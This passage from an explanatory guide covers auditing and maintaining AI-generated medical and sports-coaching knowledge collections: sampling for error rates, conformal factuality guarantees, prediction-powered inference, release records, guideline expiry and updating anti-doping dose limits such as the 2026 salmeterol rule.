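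Mistakes in high-risk items do the most harm, and auditing those items separately is much more efficient. Suppose 500 of 10,000 items deal with medicines, breath-holding or serious illness. A random sample of 300 from all 10,000 will include about 15 of them. If all 15 are sound, up to 18% of the high-risk items could still be wrong. If the experts instead draw all 300 from the high-risk items and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that at most three of the 500 are wrong.

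The team should also publish the two figures separately. It should define "severe" before the audit starts, because afterwards it will be tempted to decide that the errors it found weren't severe.

### Clustered errors and imperfect auditors

Errors also cluster in particular topics. Shrestha and Kim (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains*, had GPT-4.1 extract details such as side effects from 1,000 US drug labels. A second model, GPT-5-mini, then checked 110,664 of these details against the labels. It found that 2.3% were not fully supported overall, compared with 26% in the sections on use in children. Those sections supplied less than 2% of the details but about a fifth of the errors.

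A random sample of 300 details would include about five from the sections on children, too few to reveal the problem. Setting a minimum sample size for each topic helps. If 60 items from a topic contain no errors, the upper limit on that topic's error rate is about 5%.

Clusters cause a different problem if the team samples whole documents. Suppose a generator wrote ten questions from each guideline, and the auditors check all ten from 30 guidelines. If the generator misread a guideline, several of the questions from that guideline are probably wrong, so these 300 questions provide less information than 300 questions from 300 guidelines. The usual correction divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of items per document and ρ measures how strongly errors cluster within a document. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.3, the 300 questions count as about 81, and if the auditors find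 no errors, the upper limit on the error rate rises from 1% to 3.7%. The StreamCoach audit of coaching videos has this weakness because it sampled about 120 videos with dozens of claims each.

Real auditors miss some errors, but the calculation so far assumes they catch them all. If auditors catch a share d of errors and find none in a sample of n items, the upper limit on the error rate becomes roughly 3/(n × d). For 300 items, the limit is 1.7% if they catch 60% of errors and 3% if they catch a third, as the physicians in Biro and colleagues' simulation did. The estimate excludes any kind of omission that no auditor notices.

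Auditors can also mark correct items as wrong. If they do so 2% of the time, they will report about six errors in a flawless sample of 300. A second expert should check each reported error to remove these false alarms. This check doesn't find errors the auditors missed, so planted errors are still needed to estimate d.

### Conformal factuality

Some methods come with a mathematical guarantee. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) shows how to remove doubtful claims from a model's answer so that all the remaining claims are correct with a chosen probability, such as 90%.

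1. A model splits its answers to a set of calibration questions into single claims, and people mark each claim as true or false.
2. A scoring method rates how trustworthy each claim seems. One that worked well counts how often the claim reappears when the model answers the same question five more times.
3. For each calibration question, a program finds the lowest cut-off score that would remove every false claim.
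4. The program sorts these cut-offs from low to high and picks the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here n is the number of questions and α the tolerated error rate. With 50 questions and α = 10%, it picks the 46th.
5. In the answer to a new question, the program deletes every claim that scores below this cut-off.

The new question has its own safe cut-off, which is unknown. If the question is like the other 50, its cut-off is equally likely to fall in any of the 51 places when all the cut-offs are ranked, so the chance that it is no higher than the 46th-lowest calibration cut-off is 46/51, or 90.2%. This holds even if the scores are poor, but then the program has to delete many true claims too.

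Here, "like the others" means that the questions are exchangeable, so shuffling the new one in with the calibration questions would make no statistical difference. Questions drawn at random from one stream meet this condition.

In tests, only about a quarter to a third of the biographies GPT-4 wrote were free of false claims. The filter raised that share to about 80% by deleting roughly half of the claims.

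In this guarantee, "correct" means only that a claim is faithful to a reference, which may itself be wrong. The 90% is an average over questions and possible calibration sets. When Mohri and Hashimoto calibrated on 25 questions at a time, the actual rate typically varied by about nine percentage points from one calibration set to another.

The method's biggest weakness for advice is that it only deletes text, so even an empty answer counts as correct. If an item on breath-holding includes a warning about hyperventilation and that warning gets a low score, the filter removes it, and the dangerous remainder counts as correct.

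In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) asked GPT-3.5 how often people need a shingles vaccine. To guarantee a 90% chance that the answer contained no false claim, they had to delete nearly all of it, whereas a 63% guarantee kept almost all of it. Their method adjusts the guaranteed probability to each question and reports it, so that the stated probabilities are right on average within chosen groups, such as medical topics. A 63% chance of containing no false claim is a poor reason to release an item, but a team could use such figures to decide which items an expert should read first.

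### Later versions for medicine

Researchers have since changed what the guarantee controls. *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) uses the idea to retain important content in summaries. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) limits the share of false claims in answers to medical questions. That share is hard to control because a stricter cut-off can increase it by deleting true claims while keeping a false one with a high score.

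Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, deal with both false content and omissions in summaries of medical documents, and they flag sentences for a clinician instead of deleting them. A strong model, GPT-5, labels the errors in the calibration documents, and the cheaper GPT-5-mini scores every sentence. The system then makes two separate promises, each with a 15% target:

- At most 15% of summaries will contain an unsupported sentence that it didn't flag.
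- On average, it will fail to point out at most 15% of a document's important omissions. The calibration procedure has a 95% chance of choosing settings that achieve this.

For unsupported sentences, the system picks the cut-off with the fewest flags that satisfies:

(failed calibration documents + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ 15%

The extra 1 counts the next document as a failure in advance. The system flags a source sentence as an omission only if it seems both important and missing from the summary, and it has to calibrate the two cut-offs together. When Bedi and colleagues calibrated one cut-off and then added the other without recalibrating, the average share of missed omissions rose to between 19% and 50%. A team that adds another filter after calibration may also lose its guarantee.

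On five collections of documents, both averages stayed below 15%, but clinicians had a lot to read. For long hospital records, the system flagged 66% of the source sentences for clinicians to review, or 236 sentences per patient. Because the guarantee covers an average share of omissions, 56% to 94% of the long documents still had at least one omission that the system hadn't flagged. Even one such omission can be serious if it is, for example, a drug allergy.

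The guarantees also apply to errors as GPT-5 defines them. Two clinicians labelled 46 of the documents. On summaries of conversations between doctors and patients, the average share of missed omissions was 3% by GPT-5's labels, 7% by one clinician's and 21% by the other's. The samples are small, but 21% is above the target. In another test, Bedi and colleagues added label errors that matched the scoring model's own mistakes, and failures on the long hospital records rose to 27%. Correlated mistakes between models, discussed earlier for critics, therefore weaken these guarantees too. Calibrating on clinicians' labels avoids the problem but costs more.

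In a trial with 75 reviews, three clinicians found 50% of omissions without help. When a system flagged omissions for them, the clinicians and the system together found 79% in the same time. The 79% includes every omission the system flagged, even if the clinician did nothing about it. By an automatic measure, the edited summaries improved equally with and without the flags.

A formal guarantee still requires labelled cases. With a 15% target, the omission procedure needs at least 19 calibration documents, because 0.85¹⁹ is just under 5%. By the same calculation, a 1% target would need 299, about as many as a plain audit. None of these guarantees accounts for severity, which Bedi and colleagues leave for future work.

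The error rate can also exceed the limit a paper sets. Shrestha and Kim set a limit of 10% on the share of details accepted from radiology reports that could be wrong. Their procedure picks the lowest cut-off that met this limit on the calibration half of the data, without allowing for chance. For the accepted details, they report precision of 87.6% for GPT-4.1 and 87.0% for Llama 4 Maverick, so about 12% to 13% were wrong.

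### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, a method from 2023, doesn't filter anything. It estimates an average, such as the remaining error rate, from a model's verdicts on every item and experts' verdicts on a small random sample. The sample shows how far off the model is on average, and the method subtracts that difference:

estimate = share the model flags in the rest − (share it flags in the sample − share the experts find wrong)

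Suppose experts check 500 of 20,000 accepted items and find 20 errors (4.0%). A critic flags 32 of the same 500 (6.4%), including 16 of the 20 real errors, and 6.0% of the other 19,500. On the checked items, the critic's flag rate is 2.4 percentage points higher than the error rate. Subtracting that difference from 6.0% gives an estimated error rate of 3.6%.

Surprisingly, the critic's 19,500 extra verdicts haven't made this estimate any more precise than the experts' sample alone. When errors are rare, even a few false alarms add as much noise as the extra verdicts remove. A refinement called PPI++ deals with this by giving the critic's verdicts less weight, in this case about half:

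| Method | Estimated error rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' sample alone | 4.0% | 2.3% to 5.7% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 3.6% | 1.8% to 5.4% |
| PPI++ | 3.8% | 2.4% to 5.2% |

Without the critic, the experts would have had to check about 790 items instead of 500 to match the precision of PPI++. This saving is useful, but the critic is far from replacing the experts. Chen, Lu and colleagues prove that, in large samples, even the basic method is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen estimator, and that, for yes-or-no verdicts, no method using the same data can be more precise than PPI++ with the best weight.

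The critic doesn't have to be accurate or independent of the generator. If both models miss the same errors, the sample checked by experts still corrects the average, and a bad critic only means that experts have to check more items. But the method assumes the experts' verdicts are correct, so if they overlook half of all omissions, the estimate will leave out that half too.

The experts' sample must also be random, because the simple formula will give a wrong answer if they check mainly the items that the critic flagged. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) explains that most work of this kind assumes that earlier results don't influence which cases people judge next, although newer versions allow for such influence. The confidence intervals are also unreliable when the experts have found only a handful of errors, so the plain audit limit is safer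 then.

### When the topic or the readers change

All these figures apply to the kind of material the team tested. Even if a filter works as well on a new topic, the remaining error rate changes with the quality of the drafts. If 5% of drafts are wrong, a filter that catches 60% of errors and rejects 5% of correct drafts leaves errors in 2.2% of the drafts it accepts. If the generator is less accurate on the new topic and 20% of its drafts are wrong, the same filter leaves errors in 9.5% of accepted drafts.

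The filter's performance usually changes too. Shrestha and Kim found that GPT-4.1 was mostly too cautious about what it extracted from drug labels and too confident about radiology reports, so a cut-off chosen on the labels would accept too many errors in the reports. Document length alone can matter. When Bedi and colleagues calibrated on shorter hospital records and tested on longer ones, the share of summaries with an unflagged false sentence reached 17.5%, above the 15% target. Their cut-offs for omissions transferred better, staying within the target in 19 of 20 moves between collections.

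Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested conformal factuality on non-medical answers based on reference texts. When they calibrated on claims from GPT-4 and applied the cut-off to claims from a smaller model, the share of fully correct answers could fall below the target, most clearly in mathematics. It also fell sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding similar false claims to the calibration data restored the share to the target but left many more answers empty. A team that changes its generator should therefore calibrate again, even if the topic stays the same.

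A change of readers is harder to notice because no text changes. Suppose coaches audit 300 items on interval training for healthy club swimmers and find no errors. If a cardiac rehabilitation group starts using the collection, some of those items become wrong for the new readers, and the audit's 1% upper limit on the error rate no longer applies. Experts have to judge a new random sample for these readers, and the group needs its own estimate of severe errors.

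## Releasing, correcting and updating the knowledge

The collection should come with a release record, a document that lets outsiders judge the claim that it is validated. The record should state which readers the auditors had in mind, because otherwise a cardiac rehabilitation group can't tell that the audit didn't cover its patients.

### What a release record should hold

| Part of the record | What to publish |
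|---|---|
| Sources | Title, edition, language and date, with the exact passage behind each item |
| Drafting | Models with their versions, full prompts, number of tries per item |
| Rules | Text and code of each rule, its source, and the items it tested |
| Filtering | Number of drafts before and after each step, and the rejected drafts with reasons |
| Expert review | Reviewers' qualifications, the part each person checked, time per item, edits |
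| Audit | How the team drew the sample, its size, the errors found, the definition of "severe" |
| Scope | Intended readers, and uses that nobody checked |
| Versions | Version number, release date, list of changes, review date for each item |

A release should include the rejected drafts because they are informative. A coach who read the 50 swimming drafts that failed could see in an hour whether the 12 rules had stopped dangerous advice or only trivial faults. The rejected drafts should go in a separate, clearly marked file, because a retrieval system that indexed them would present them as advice. The counts also have to add up, unlike those for SafeMed-R1.

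Listing the unchecked uses requires imagining how else the knowledge might be used. Suppose a cardiologist approves an item about exercising with a beta blocker. The advice may be medically sound but could still lead an athlete to break anti-doping rules. The Athletics Integrity Unit's *Understand the Prohibited List* explains that the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) bans beta blockers in disciplines where they may improve steadiness. If nobody compared the collection with anti-doping rules, the record should state that.

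Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues published the data, prompts, filtering procedure and code behind their medical models. By their own comparison, none of six earlier medical models was released with the pipeline that produced its synthetic data. They call their collection "clinician-audited", which many readers would have taken to mean much more than it does, but they also describe the process, so readers can find out that physicians saw only the prompts and a few sample items.

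A statement with numbers is better than any such label, for example: "Two sports physicians approved each of the 500 high-risk items. In March 2026, other experts checked 300 random items from the rest and found two errors, so the error rate across the rest is probably below 2.1%. Nobody checked the advice for children."

An audit result also applies only to the version audited. Ye and colleagues audited version 1.0 of MedCalc-Bench, and its makers began releasing versions 1.1 and 1.2 while the researchers were finishing their paper, so their error estimate doesn't cover the later versions. Companies that report a score on such a test should give the version number, so that nobody has to rerun the test to work out which version they used.

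### How fast recommendations go out of date

Researchers followed 113 recommendations in four Spanish national guidelines from 2008 and 2009 on depression, prostate cancer, stroke and childhood obesity. They estimated that 92% were still valid after one year, 86% after two, 81% after three and 78% after four. They used a broad standard, counting a recommendation as out of date once a study appeared that could justify an update. New evidence reversed the direction of only one recommendation, and the assessors often disagreed about which studies mattered.

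An item that combines several recommendations goes out of date faster. If it relies on three, and each independently has a 92% chance of still being current after a year, the chance that all three are still current is 0.92³, or about 78%.

Where research moves quickly, advice can go out of date much sooner. *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations* (McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues, 2024) tracked 1,182 recommendations that NICE published between March 2020 and August 2022. They came from "living" guidelines, which NICE updates one recommendation at a time as evidence arrives. The median lifespan was 739 days overall, 335 days for drug treatments and 775 days for other treatments.

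COVID-19 was an extreme case. McFarlane and colleagues cite a median of five years for NICE's ordinary guidelines, though that figure is for whole guidelines. Their count also includes changes unrelated to evidence, such as corrected links and recommendations moved to another guideline. Still, drug advice plausibly goes out of date faster in other fields too.

Recommendations based on quantitative studies lasted a median of 321 days, compared with 739 for those based on committee consensus. Consensus recommendations can last longer without being more reliable. If nobody runs trials on a question, as is the case for much coaching knowledge, no new result will prompt an update, and the old advice can stay in place whether or not it is right.

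Looking for new evidence takes a lot of work. The Spanish project needed 43 people and about 1,170 hours, and only 69 of the 39,136 references it retrieved mattered for the sampled recommendations. Language models could do much of the first screening, but they missed most of the committee's changes in the Onkopedia experiment, which is a reason to leave the decisions to experts. The Spanish researchers suggest searching every 6 to 12 months, which seems a sensible default for medical items, with more frequent checks for drugs.

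A team can't count on guideline publishers to update their guidelines on schedule. In *Rigour of development of European Society of Cardiology, American College of Cardiology*, a review of 76 European and US heart guidelines from 2013 to 2024, the guidelines' scores for having an update procedure were among their lowest.

### Rules that change every year

Anti-doping rules are easier to keep up with because WADA updates its list of banned substances and methods, the Prohibited List, every year. It publishes each new edition months before the 1 January start date. UK Anti-Doping's *2025 Prohibited List* (2024) describes a new 12-hour limit on formoterol, an asthma medicine. The next edition put a similar limit on salmeterol, another asthma medicine. An item about banned substances should therefore expire on 31 December unless someone renews it.

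A yearly check isn't quite enough, though, because WADA can add substances at any time, as The FA's *2024 Prohibited List* warns footballers, and official explanations change between editions. UK Anti-Doping's *The 2026 Prohibited List* (2025), a summary of that year's changes, has two dated amendments. The 2026 rules ban drawing an athlete's blood except for purposes such as medical tests, doping control and donation. On 12 December, after WADA had clarified the rule, UK Anti-Doping amended its summary to cover blood taken for research, which the rule allows if the study has ethical approval. A generator working from the List's own wording, which doesn't mention research, could easily have drafted advice that athletes should refuse to give blood for research.

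Some items need their own review date. Semaglutide and tirzepatide, the drugs in Ozempic and Mounjaro, will not be on WADA's banned list in 2027, according to Mile A Minute's *Weight-loss drugs like Ozempic and Mounjaro avoid WADA’s banned list in 2027* (2026). WADA considers the evidence insufficient for a ban, but it is monitoring their use, has started a second study and will review the matter in September 2027. An item saying that athletes may use these drugs is correct for 2027, but someone should recheck it that September.

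### Retracted papers

Journals retract papers for fraud or serious error, sometimes years after publication. An item drafted from a retracted paper can represent it accurately and still have no valid evidence to support it.

Language models are bad at identifying retracted articles. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, tested three downloadable models on 161 high-profile retracted articles, giving them the titles and abstracts but no internet access. Their answers wrongly described the article as not retracted in 82% of cases for gpt-oss-120b, 84% for Gemma 3 and 88% for DeepSeek R1. Even when they correctly identified an article as retracted, the reasons they gave were often wrong.

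False alarms were very rare, with 55 among 34,070 full-text articles that journals had not retracted. A model's claim that a paper has been retracted is therefore worth checking, but the absence of such a claim is almost no evidence that the paper has not been retracted. Gpt-oss-120b also drafted the Meditron guideline questions, so this weakness affects a model that teams use in practice to draft material.

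Models with web search may be better at spotting retracted papers if they check for them, but an ordinary program is more dependable. It can check the identifier of every cited paper against a retraction database before drafting and then every week. It will miss indirect cases, such as a guideline that relies on a retracted trial, unless the team also records the main studies behind each guideline recommendation.

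### Updating one dose limit

The salmeterol change shows what an update involves. Until the end of 2025, athletes could inhale up to 200 micrograms of the drug in 24 hours. WADA's *Prohibited List 2026* (2025) keeps that maximum but adds a limit of 100 micrograms over 8 hours "starting from any dose". Sport Integrity Australia, the national anti-doping agency, explains that WADA wanted to prevent possible performance benefits beyond treating asthma. An athlete who needs more must obtain a therapeutic use exemption, permission to use a banned substance for medical reasons.

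Suppose a collection contains this item, approved in early 2025: "You can inhale up to 200 micrograms of salmeterol in 24 hours without an exemption." The 24-hour limit is the same in 2026, but a swimmer who misses her morning dose and takes all 200 micrograms in the evening now breaks the rules. The new edition of the rules has made the item incomplete, and omissions are the kind of error that critics most often miss.

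The first step is to notice that a source has changed. WADA published the 2026 List on 24 September 2025, 99 days before it took effect. WADA (2025) also summarised the differences from the previous edition, so a team can skip much of the comparison. For sources without such a summary, a program can save a copy and report any later changes. NICE also watches for less obvious triggers, including new laws, drug safety warnings and withdrawals from the market.

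Next, the team finds everything that depends on the changed passage. If each item's record names its source passage, a query returns all items based on the section about asthma drugs. But other items may mention the limit in passing, so the team should also search for "salmeterol" and for brand names of inhalers that contain it.

Such mentions are easy to miss. The South African Institute for Drug-Free Sport's *Duoasma Inhaler* page, about a product with salmeterol, gives the new 8-hour limit. An undated version of the institute's *VILANTEROL* page, about a related drug, lists the salmeterol limit without the 8-hour part, though the institute may have corrected it since. That version refers to the 2025 List but also lacks the formoterol limit introduced that year, so an edition number doesn't prove that anyone updated the content. The incomplete salmeterol limit would probably not harm someone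 who takes vilanterol, but a retrieval system might use the passage to answer a question about salmeterol.

The third step is to change the rule check. In the notation used earlier, the obvious addition is:

`reject(Item) :- salmeterol(Item), dose_8h(Item, D), D > 100.`

This rule rejects an item that recommends more than 100 micrograms in 8 hours, but it does not reject the outdated item, which gives no 8-hour figure. The team needs another rule that rejects any item with a daily limit for salmeterol but no 8-hour limit.

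The phrase "starting from any dose" is also easy to code wrongly. A swimmer who inhales 100 micrograms at 7 a.m. and another 100 at 2 p.m. has taken 200 within 8 hours. A program that splits the day into fixed eight-hour blocks from midnight would put the two doses in different blocks and wrongly allow them. The team should test the new code on a few such schedules, some legal and some not, before running it on the collection.

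Then the affected items go through the pipeline again. An editor or the generator adds the missing limit, the rule checks and the critic run on the new text, and a sports physician or pharmacist reads it, since the advice has changed. Each item that the search found but the team left unchanged needs a note of who made that decision and why.

The release date also matters. The new salmeterol limit is stricter, so athletes who followed it in November 2025 complied with both the old limit and the new one. Early release is dangerous when a rule becomes looser. The 2025 List lifted the ban on beta blockers in skiing and snowboarding. If a team had updated its item when WADA published that List in September 2024, a skier could have relied on it in December and broken the rule still in force. Each version of an item therefore needs a start date and an end date, and the retrieval system has to use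 them to select the version in force.

Finally, the team tells its users what changed. UK Anti-Doping's *The 2026 Prohibited List* page now opens with a link to the 2027 summary and a notice that the page is a year old. Such a notice doesn't reach people using a downloaded copy, so a team should keep a list of known users and send them the identifiers of changed items. The list should include people who trained a model on the old version, because wrong answers can make later models worse and deleting an item doesn't undo the training.

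The notice should explain whether the old item was wrong from the start or had only become outdated. If it was wrong from the start, people who acted on it months ago may need to do something about it.

NICE took an average of 29 days to publish an update to its COVID-19 recommendations after a trigger. That is too long to leave a dangerous item in use, so the team should withdraw it the same day and then work on the replacement.

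Teams with anti-doping items have to repeat all this now, because the 2027 List takes effect in January. A new edition of the World Anti-Doping Code, the rules behind the List, takes effect then too. WADA was preparing for it in early December, according to Euronews' *WADA prepares for new Anti-Doping Code to take effect* (2026). The 2026 List cites several articles of the Code by number, so items that quote those articles need checking even if the substances they mention haven't changed.

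### Who answers for an error

In sport, a reader may be punished for the team's mistake. Athletes are strictly responsible for any prohibited substance in their bodies, as the Athletics Integrity Unit explains, and a violation doesn't depend on intent. A runner who exceeds a limit because a chatbot gave last year's rule has still broken the current rule. Anti-doping items should therefore show which edition of the rules they rely on and link to WADA's text. A team that works in another language should keep the English wording on file, because it prevails if the English and French versions conflict.

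A 2016 US law exempts software that gives recommendations to health professionals from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, the professionals can independently review the basis for each recommendation. That would be difficult if an item had no visible source. The exemption doesn't cover software that advises patients directly.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024 and taking effect in stages, requires organisations that use a "high-risk" AI system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The system's design must let them override its output and help them stay aware of automation bias. Many collections of coaching advice probably fall outside the high-risk category, but the requirements are sensible for them too. Reviewers can provide little oversight if they must approve 90 explanations a day or have no power to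 stop a release.

For the same reason, a reviewer whose name is on an item shouldn't be solely responsible for it. The team chose the sources, prompts and workload, and decided how much evidence was enough for release. It should name one person who answers for the collection and can withdraw an item without waiting for a meeting. It should also give readers an address for reporting errors and publish a dated reply to each report in the public list of changes, even when it rejects the report, so that the next reader with the same doubt can see how the team resolved it.
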